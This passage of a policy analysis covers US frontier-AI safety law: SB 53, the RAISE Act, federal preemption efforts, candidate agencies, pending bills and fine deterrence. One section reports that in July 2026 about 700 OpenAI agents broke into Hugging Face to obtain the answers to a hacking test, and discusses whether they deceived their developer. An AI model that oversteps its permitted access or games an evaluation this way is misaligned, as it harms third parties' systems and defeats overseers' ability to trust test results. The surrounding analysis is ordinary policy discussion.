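SB 53 requires developers to publish their frameworks on their websites, so it is easy to check whether they have done so, but it is much harder to tell whether the law has improved safety. The legislature found that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, so the frameworks' existence is weak evidence that the law changed anything. The most detailed assessment so far is *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. It lists basic questions that California faces as it implements the law, such as how detailed a framework should be and which companies the law should cover.

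The report calls the law a "critical first step" but says the state should strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and make sure it is told about serious incidents. The report is well informed but not entirely detached. One contributor now works for the state office that receives the incident reports, another has moved to Anthropic, and an adviser has moved to OpenAI.

No official count of incidents is available yet. California's Office of Emergency Services must produce annual summaries with anonymised figures from 1 January 2027, and individual reports are exempt from the state's public records law. New York's summaries start a year later.

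The best-known test of the reporting rule came in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The incident did not involve misuse. About 700 AI agents took part in the attack to get the answers to a hacking test, according to Mission Local. A deputy director of the Office of Emergency Services said at a hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report. OpenAI and outside investigators made the details public instead.

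LawAI, a legal research institute, is less sure that the incident was exempt. Three of the four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm, so the dispute is about the fourth, in which a model deceives its developer. That category excludes tests designed to provoke deception. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, so the exclusion arguably doesn't apply, but someone would still have to show that the agents deceived OpenAI and materially increased a catastrophic risk.

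A second weakness is that California's 15-day reporting period starts only when the developer discovers an incident, which gives developers with poor monitoring more time. In this case, KQED reports that Hugging Face found and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. Even if the event had been reportable, the 15 days would not have started until OpenAI discovered it.

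The episode has increased pressure for a stronger law. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, now says that Newsom should have signed SB 1047 (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI has also asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Its request deserves attention, though tougher rules would bind its competitors too.

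California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation of OpenAI in September and subpoenaed details of its security, according to Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. In November he sued the company, alleging that its lack of safeguards led to the hack, as CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reports. The suit may not have been brought under SB 53, since California also has general laws against unfair and deceptive business practices. It counts as an SB 53 enforcement action only if the complaint cites that law. The office's view that the hack was not reportable would not prevent a claim that OpenAI had broken its own framework.

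New York is still preparing to enforce the RAISE Act. Its Department of Financial Services opened a registration portal on 10 November, and Attorney General Letitia James announced an enforcement unit a week later, with hiring under way, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The unit will also develop policy proposals. The department must publish a list of the large developers that have registered, which will give outsiders an official starting point for checking who has complied that California does not offer.

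### The federal challenge

On 11 December 2025, eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that his administration considers burdensome. The order required the Attorney General to create an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge such laws in court. The task force can argue that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, conflicts with existing federal regulations, or is otherwise unlawful.

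The order also directed the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws, including any that compel developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. The order also called for the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models. Agencies had to prepare recommendations for a federal statute that would override state laws, as Chambers' *Fintech 2026* (2026) notes.

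The executive order does not suspend SB 53 or the RAISE Act. An executive order cannot override a state statute by itself, so the administration needs a court ruling, an act of Congress or a valid federal regulation to block either law. The task force's possible legal arguments vary in strength.

- Interstate commerce. Both laws affect companies based elsewhere, but they treat local and out-of-state developers alike. In National Pork Producers Council v. Ross (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California law on pork that mostly affected farmers in other states. That makes this argument difficult.
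- Conflict with federal rules. The main federal scheme for testing frontier models is voluntary, and a developer can take part in it while also reporting to the states. This looks like the weakest of the three.
- Free speech. In X Corp. v. Bonta (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they moderate certain kinds of content. A developer could object in the same way to publishing its views on catastrophic risk. California could answer that a safety framework describes a company's own product and practices, which courts usually let states regulate more freely.

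The free speech argument is the most serious, but it mainly threatens the public documents. Confidential reports of deaths and injuries would be much easier to defend.

SB 53 also exempts cases where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal agency, an exception the federal government could use without going to court. If a defence contract prohibited a developer from disclosing certain security details, the contract would prevail on that point.

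The order has not stopped the states so far. Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI despite the President's warning. California was pressing its case against OpenAI in November and New York was registering developers, and neither action suggests that a court has blocked the state's law. A suit could be pending or be filed at any time, so a compliance lead should check the federal court dockets in both states before relying on either statute.

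### One national rule or several state laws

The usual argument for a single national rule is that 50 different state laws would make developers spend money on paperwork instead of safety. Developers that serve the whole country cannot easily build one model for California and another for New York, so the strictest state may set policy for everyone. States also lack the federal government's classified information about weapons and foreign hackers, which helps officials judge whether a stolen model is dangerous.

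The cost argument is weaker against these two laws than against state AI laws in general. New York rewrote its Act to match California's, which could ease compliance for companies in both states, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Both laws define a frontier model and a critical safety incident the same way. A developer that meets New York's 72-hour reporting deadline will normally meet California's too, and can send much the same report to both states.

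Supporters of state laws argue that nobody yet knows which rules work. Ziosi and colleagues write that officials risk locking in bad policy if they act early and leaving people exposed if they wait. They see SB 53 as a way to collect evidence that could inform federal policy. Newsom presented the law as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

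Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, and LawAI notes that it defines a critical safety incident the same way as the California and New York laws. None of the three requires developers to report a theft of model weights that has not yet hurt anyone, so comparing the states' results will not show whether earlier reports would have helped. New York's shorter deadline and public register will allow some useful comparisons. If New York's office also required developers to report these thefts, comparing its results with those of the other two states would test that policy.

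States also need a way to combine what they learn. An attack may involve a developer in California, a victim in New York and a cloud company in Virginia, and each state may receive only some of the information. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes sharing confidential reports between states through an existing platform for financial regulators. That would help the states that receive the reports, but a federal agency could more easily connect the reports with intelligence from abroad.

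Both laws allow the state to let developers follow a federal incident-reporting standard instead of its own, provided that the federal standard is at least substantially equivalent. New York would still require a copy of each report. The federal government could therefore give developers a single reporting system without first overriding the state laws.

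## Choosing the agency and the measure to close a gap

A single federal system for incident reports would close only one of the gaps in US coverage. The table shows the results of the coverage test for the five routes, counting only binding measures as they stand in December 2026. New York's law does not take effect until 1 January 2027.

| Route | Whom the main rules reach | What they require | Who checks | What follows a breach |
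|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abuse of a hosted model | Abusers, under computer-crime and fraud laws. Developers above 10^26 operations, under state laws | Abusers must not break in or defraud. Large developers must follow their own safety frameworks | Prosecutors, state attorneys general | Prison for abusers, fines of up to $1 million (California) or $3 million (New York) for large developers |
| Open-weight release | The same developers | A short public report at release | State attorneys general | The same fines, for large developers only |
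| Theft or leak of weights | Thieves, under trade secret and computer-crime laws. The same developers | Large developers must describe their own security practices and follow them | Prosecutors, state attorneys general | Prison for thieves, the same fines for large developers |
| Distillation | No one by name | Whatever the provider's terms of service say | The provider | A lawsuit that is hard to enforce in China |
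| Access by foreign users | Anyone who exports | A licence for military-intelligence users, or whenever BIS demands one by letter | BIS | Fines, up to 20 years in prison |

The law is fairly hard on people who break in, steal or defraud, but asks little of anyone who could stop them. That leaves these gaps:

- No federal agency can make a developer submit a model for testing before release. The voluntary scheme calls for a benchmark of hacking only.
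- A developer doesn't have to report stolen weights until the theft hurts someone, and no general law sets a minimum level of security.
- No rule clearly lets the government stop a developer from publishing dangerous weights. State duties begin at 10^26 operations, a level that several of the strongest open models don't reach.
- No statute deals with distillation by name.
- Developers can usually keep quiet about serious misuse, unless it involves child sexual abuse material or causes harm on the scale that state laws cover.
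- BIS can cut off foreign users within hours without publishing its criteria, but no agency has a similar power over users inside the United States.

### From a gap to a draft rule

Someone who wants to close one of these gaps can work through seven steps, illustrated here with a theft of model weights that has not yet hurt anyone.

1. State the gap as an event. "A developer finds that an intruder has copied its weights, and tells no one" gives a drafter something to work with. "AI security is inadequate" does not.
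2. Ask whether existing authority suffices. Executive Order 14110 used the Defense Production Act to demand reports on the security of weights, so a President could probably demand reports of theft in the same way. That would be quick, but the next President could revoke it. A lasting duty needs a statute.
3. Choose the point of control. Only the developer, and perhaps its cloud provider, can see the logs that reveal the copying. For a downloaded model the answer would be different, and might be the company that sells synthetic DNA.
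4. Pick the agency. It should be able to do something with the report on the day it arrives, such as investigate the intruder or warn other developers.
5. Set the trigger. It should be a fact the developer can recognise at the time, such as unauthorised copying of unreleased weights. A trigger that depends on injuries comes too late.
6. Decide who checks. A concealed theft leaves no public trace, so the rule needs auditors who can read access logs and protection for employees who speak up.
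7. Set the penalty. It has to cost more than the developer could expect to save by keeping quiet.

Many proposals start at the fourth step, with an argument about which agency should be in charge.

### Which agency could do the job

| Agency | Legal power over developers | Expertise | Access to secrets | Conflicts of mission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | None without an agreement | Tests for biology, chemistry and hacking | Can test in classified settings | Part of a department that promotes American AI |
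| BIS | Strong, but over exports only | Licensing and trade | Intelligence from other agencies | Weighs security against trade |
| NSA | Decides which models are covered, cannot delay them | Hacking | The most of any candidate | Also breaks into foreign computers |
| CISA | Mostly advisory | Defending networks | Some | Relies on companies' goodwill |
| Energy Department | None over AI developers in general | Nuclear weapons, and biology at its national laboratories | Nuclear secrets | Works with AI companies on its own research |
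| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Can sue over deceptive or unfair practices | Consumer protection, data security | Little | Few |
| A new office | Whatever Congress grants | None at first | Depends on its staff's clearances | Few at first |

One agency has the most legal power, and another knows the most about models. BIS issued the June order against Anthropic, but its head pointed to CAISI for the technical evaluation, and CAISI cannot compel anything. BIS would also be the wrong choice for most misuse, because its powers apply only when something or someone involved is foreign.

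The NSA has the best hackers, but it also has a conflict of interest. Unpatched flaws help it spy on foreign networks, so it has a reason to keep secret some of the flaws a model finds. The government has a review process for deciding when to disclose such flaws, but outsiders see little of it. CISA has no such conflict, and a 2022 law directs it to collect incident reports from operators of critical infrastructure. It is therefore a natural place to report stolen model weights, along with the FBI. But CISA would be a poor judge of whether a model can help someone grow a virus.

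Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, have proposed the Energy Department as the agency. Their bill, S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), would set up a federal testing programme and give Congress the data to decide on permanent rules. Developers could not put an advanced system on the market until it met the programme's safety criteria, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). The department would have 90 days to start the programme, and developers that refused to comply would face fines of at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). Within 360 days, the department would also have to recommend a permanent system, with licensing and a new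 agency among the options, according to MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September 2025.

It makes sense to involve the Energy Department because its national laboratories already employ people with security clearances who understand weapons. But 90 days is very little time to build a programme that every advanced model must pass, and if the programme started late, developers would be unable to release any advanced models until it was running.

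The FTC could use existing law to sue a developer that advertised safeguards it didn't have. But it usually can't fine a company for a first offence of this kind, and probably nobody on its staff could judge whether a biology test was any good.

Congress could also create an office for the purpose. A 2024 bill would have set up an AI Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models, certain chips and cloud services. The leading House bill of 2026, the FRONTIER Act, would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the bill creates the position only in a definition. According to the post, the bill gives the office no budget, no special hiring powers and very limited authority to charge fees, yet expects major regulations within 180 days. The post favors using CAISI, which already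 has staff. Similarly, a June text from the House Science Committee (2026) would have the Commerce Secretary establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation within 60 days.

The post is right about the deadline, since finding an Under Secretary could easily take most of the 180 days. But an office that both tests models and decides whether to restrict them has nobody to catch its mistakes, which is also the main complaint about the NSA's role under Executive Order 14409. A better arrangement would give CAISI a statutory right to test, with the NSA and the national laboratories handling the classified parts, and leave the decision about restrictions to an official who did not run the tests.

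### What the federal bills would do

Four proposals were under discussion in the second half of 2026, in addition to the Hawley–Blumenthal bill and narrower bills on distillation and defence contracts.

| Proposal | Misuse | Theft | Open weights | State law | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Safety frameworks, audits, incident reports | Frameworks must cover weight security | A report on open-source security | Overrides laws on model development for three years | Discussion draft, June 2026 |
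| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | The same, plus emergency orders | Report within 72 hours | Public report at release, emergency orders | Overrides laws on three subjects, with no end date | Introduced in July, update announced on 19 November |
| SAFE AI Act | Safety frameworks, incident reports, emergency powers | Not in the sponsors' announcement | Not in the sponsors' announcement | Sets a minimum that states can exceed | Outline of 19 November, bill text to follow |
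| Senate draft | Duty to design against catastrophic risks | Not among the reported terms | Power to block unsafe releases | Overrides state AI laws | No published text as of 14 September |

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June. Developers would report critical safety incidents to the director of CAISI, who would also license outside auditors, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). IAPP's *A view from DC* notes that large developers would need an audit twice a year and that the auditors would get protection from liability. Developers' frameworks would have to describe how they secure unreleased weights. The draft text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act* (2026), also includes a report on the security of weights,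 data centres and open-source software, which would inform later rules but would not itself prevent theft.

Most of the argument was about state law. Roll Call reported that the draft would have overridden state rules "specifically regulating the development" of a model. These included a California law on disclosing training data, which has little to do with weapons or theft. Brad Carson, head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would turn a floor for state legislation into a federal ceiling. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but judged that its preemption of state law would make it do more harm than good as written.

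**The FRONTIER Act.** In July the sponsors took the frontier-model rules out of the larger draft and introduced them as a separate bill (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) sorts developers into three tiers.

- A frontier developer has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. It must publish a report with each new model and report critical safety incidents.
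- A large frontier developer has also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. It must publish a safety framework, follow it and pay for a yearly audit of whether it does.
- A very large frontier developer has passed $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending over the same period. A licensed outside body must assess at least every six months whether its safeguards are good enough.

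A heavily funded laboratory with modest sales would count as large under this bill, which is an improvement on the state laws.

The FRONTIER Act also covers more kinds of hacking. California counts a cyberattack only if no human meaningfully supervises the model. The bill adds help with a "cyber weapon", which it doesn't define, whether or not a person is in charge. The harm must still exceed 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, so a developer would not have to report the typical extortion case.

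The bill is much stronger than state law on theft. It treats unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights as a critical safety incident even if no one is injured, and a developer would have to report the incident within three days of discovering it. The Under Secretary would also set minimum requirements for frameworks, which must address the security of unreleased weights. This would be the first general federal power to set a security standard for AI developers.

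The bill gives less attention to open weights. A developer must publish a report before or when it releases a model's weights, and releasing the weights of an existing model is one of the changes that can require a new report. But the Under Secretary can raise the 10^26 threshold and cannot lower it, so a small developer with an efficient model that is good at hacking would stay outside the bill's scope no matter how dangerous later models of that size became.

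The bill's most powerful provision lets the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk".

1. The Secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination. The developer normally gets a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent. The order lasts up to 45 days.
2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request, and has to show adequate evidence for the order.
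3. A final order needs a written finding. It lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it on a new finding.
4. The federal district court in Washington can review a final order. Except on constitutional claims, no court can touch a provisional one before then.

The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material chance of great harm. Read literally, the definition covers a model that creates such a chance today, even if any attack is years away. A court might read the phrase more narrowly, but the drafters would do better to say how soon the harm must be likely.

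An order would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained substantially on its answers. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them, so it would not be a general rule against distillation. It would not bind a laboratory in Beijing that had copied the model through false accounts, or a stranger who had already downloaded the weights.

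The emergency section would be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. It might not have prevented the June order against Anthropic, which it appears to address. The Commerce Department based that order on possible use by foreign military intelligence, and it could use the same grounds again. Under the new procedure, the 18-day shutdown would still have ended well before a court could review a provisional order, but Anthropic would at least have received written reasons and a list of conditions for lifting the order.

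The federal Act would limit state laws more than the narrower parts of the June draft did, because its override would not expire. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets of the override. States could no longer set their own requirements for developers on disclosure, outside audits or incident reports about catastrophic risk. They would keep general laws, rules on how people use AI, and protections for children. State attorneys general could also opt in to receive the federal reports and sue under the federal Act.

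The override of state laws would take effect on enactment, but the federal framework duty would begin a year later and the reporting system could take 180 days. Developers might therefore have no incident-reporting duty for several months. *Congress moves at tech pace* also warns that courts might strike down the federal rules after the state laws have gone. A clause that kept each state duty in force until its federal replacement took effect would solve the first problem. It could also solve the second if it revived state law when a court struck down the replacement.

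The bill went to two House committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). On 19 November Trahan released a summary of an updated version, with the full text to follow, Targeted News Service reported. The July provisions will need to be checked against that text.

Also on 19 November, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of a competing bill, the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. According to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the bill would require safety frameworks and incident reports, with civil penalties and a "targeted emergency authority" to stop dangerous models. Maloy, a Utah Republican, said it would bring in outsiders to check developers' work. It differs most clearly from the FRONTIER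 Act in how it treats state law, since Jacobs calls it "a floor – not a ceiling". The sponsors were still asking experts for advice on the text.

In September the Senate majority leader, John Thune, was negotiating a bill with Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. According to Stan, the bill would require developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks and would let the federal government block unsafe releases, though a company could challenge that decision in court. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts on testing. Gold (2026) wrote in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* on 10 September that senators from both parties might introduce an AI safety bill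 the following week, but four days later the draft still had no public text.

A power to block releases would address open weights better than any other measure on this list, because it could apply before anyone downloads them. Whether it would cover an efficient model from a small company depends on how the senators define the most advanced capabilities.

### What a fine can deter

Suppose a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue breaks one of these rules.

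| Penalty | Amount | Share of annual revenue |
|---|---|---|
| California's maximum for one violation | $1 million | 0.002% |
| New York's maximum for a repeat violation | $3 million | 0.006% |
| FRONTIER Act, ordinary violation that lasts 30 days | Up to $30 million | 0.06% |
| FRONTIER Act, 30 days of defying an emergency order | Up to $300 million | 0.6% |
| European Union's ceiling for developers of general-purpose models | $1.5 billion | 3% |

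The company takes in $1 million about every ten and a half minutes, so California's fine would hardly matter to it financially, though it could embarrass the company.

A fine deters a company that cares only about money if

chance of paying × size of the fine > gain from the violation.

If the company would earn an extra $400 million by releasing a model a month before its safeguards were ready, and it saw a 50% chance of being fined, the fine would have to exceed $800 million to deter it. Among the penalties in the table, only the European ceiling is high enough. The FRONTIER Act's penalty of $10 million a day would take 80 days to reach $800 million, so it would deter only long violations.

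Concealment is different because the chance of discovery is lower. If hiding a theft saves the company $20 million in lost contracts and it expects only a 10% chance of exposure, the fine has to exceed $200 million. At $1 million a day, the FRONTIER Act's fine reaches that figure after 200 days of concealment. A daily fine suits this case well because it grows for as long as the company keeps the secret. Protecting whistleblowers could make a smaller fine sufficient. If the chance of exposure rose to 50%, a fine of just over $40 million would be enough.

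These sums leave out a good deal. The European figure is a maximum, and regulators often impose less. Executives also worry about their reputations and about going to prison. Under the FRONTIER Act, anyone who wilfully violates an emergency order could be imprisoned for up to ten years, which a company can't treat as a business expense. The order itself may matter most, because this company would lose about $137 million a day in revenue if it had to take every product off the market.

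Fixed fines are hard on small companies. The FRONTIER Act's ordinary penalty applies to every frontier developer, and a company with $30 million in annual revenue would owe a full year's revenue after 30 days. Fines set as a percentage of revenue are too light on small companies, since 3% of $30 million is only $900,000. The European Union addresses this by capping fines at 3% of revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Neither kind of fine has much effect on a foreign developer with no assets or customers in the country that imposes it.

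### Five kinds of measure

Reporting is the cheapest measure and the easiest to defend. A prompt report lets other developers look for the same intruder and warns hospitals and banks that criminals may soon have a new tool. It doesn't bring the weights back, however, and a central file of incidents would be an attractive target for spies. The FRONTIER Act restricts access to the reports, although it explicitly exempts only the outside assessors' material from freedom-of-information requests. Its larger weakness is that it doesn't protect employees from being fired for using the confidential reporting channel. The June draft had such protections, and Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* lists their absence among its complaints.

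Security standards can prevent some thefts, while reporting requirements only record them. But standards become outdated, and a company that has met an old one may stop looking for new kinds of attack. This is a reason to put the security duty in a statute and the details in regulations, which the FRONTIER Act would have the Under Secretary review every year. SL3, the level meant to stop criminal groups and disgruntled employees, would be a sensible starting point.

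The science behind mandatory testing is immature. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes a federal blueprint published by OpenAI on this ground, saying that the blueprint's main requirements, including evaluations of severe risks and outside audits, depend on methods "that do not yet exist". This is a strong argument against requiring a model to pass a fixed test. It is a weaker argument against requiring developers to hand over a model for examination, because a tester can find a serious danger without being able to prove that a model is safe. CAISI and its British counterpart have found such dangers several times.

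The FRONTIER Act tries to avoid the problem by letting private assessors propose their own methods, which the Under Secretary must approve. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, prefers this to writing technical standards into law because best practice will change. But the duty to hire an assessor starts a year after the Under Secretary licenses one with room for clients, so the duty never starts if no applicant is good enough. Assessors must also judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. A company can always forecast enormous benefits, and these may go to different people from those at risk.

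Liability requires neither a tester nor an agency. A developer that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent it, including harm that no regulator has thought of. But the worst harms would cost more than any company could pay. If a model helped someone start an epidemic that did $2 trillion of damage, a developer with $50 billion in revenue could pay for only a small part of it, so it would have too little reason to spend money on prevention. Victims would also struggle to prove which model the attacker had used, especially if he had run it at home. Compulsory insurance would help cover the damages, but victims would still need that proof. A duty of care like the one in the Senate draft is more promising if a government lawyer can enforce it before anyone gets hurt. For ordinary crimes, such as an attack on a single hospital, lawsuits after the event could work reasonably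 well.

Licensing is the only one of the five that reliably stops a dangerous model before release. It also gives officials the most room to delay a product, favour a company with friends in Washington or punish one without them, and Anthropic's experience in 2026 makes it reasonable to fear that they would. For published weights, a licence would also face a First Amendment challenge. Drug regulation offers a partial answer. A company can usually begin testing a new drug on people 30 days after it applies, unless the Food and Drug Administration objects. A licence for AI models could work in a similar way. It could be required only for models that reach a measured level of danger, and officials could be required to decide by a short deadline, give written reasons for any refusal and allow a quick appeal to a judge.

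That would be excessive for most hosted models, because an emergency order can still switch them off. It makes more sense for a model that can guide a novice through making a virus and whose developer plans to publish the weights, because an order issued a day after the release would be too late.
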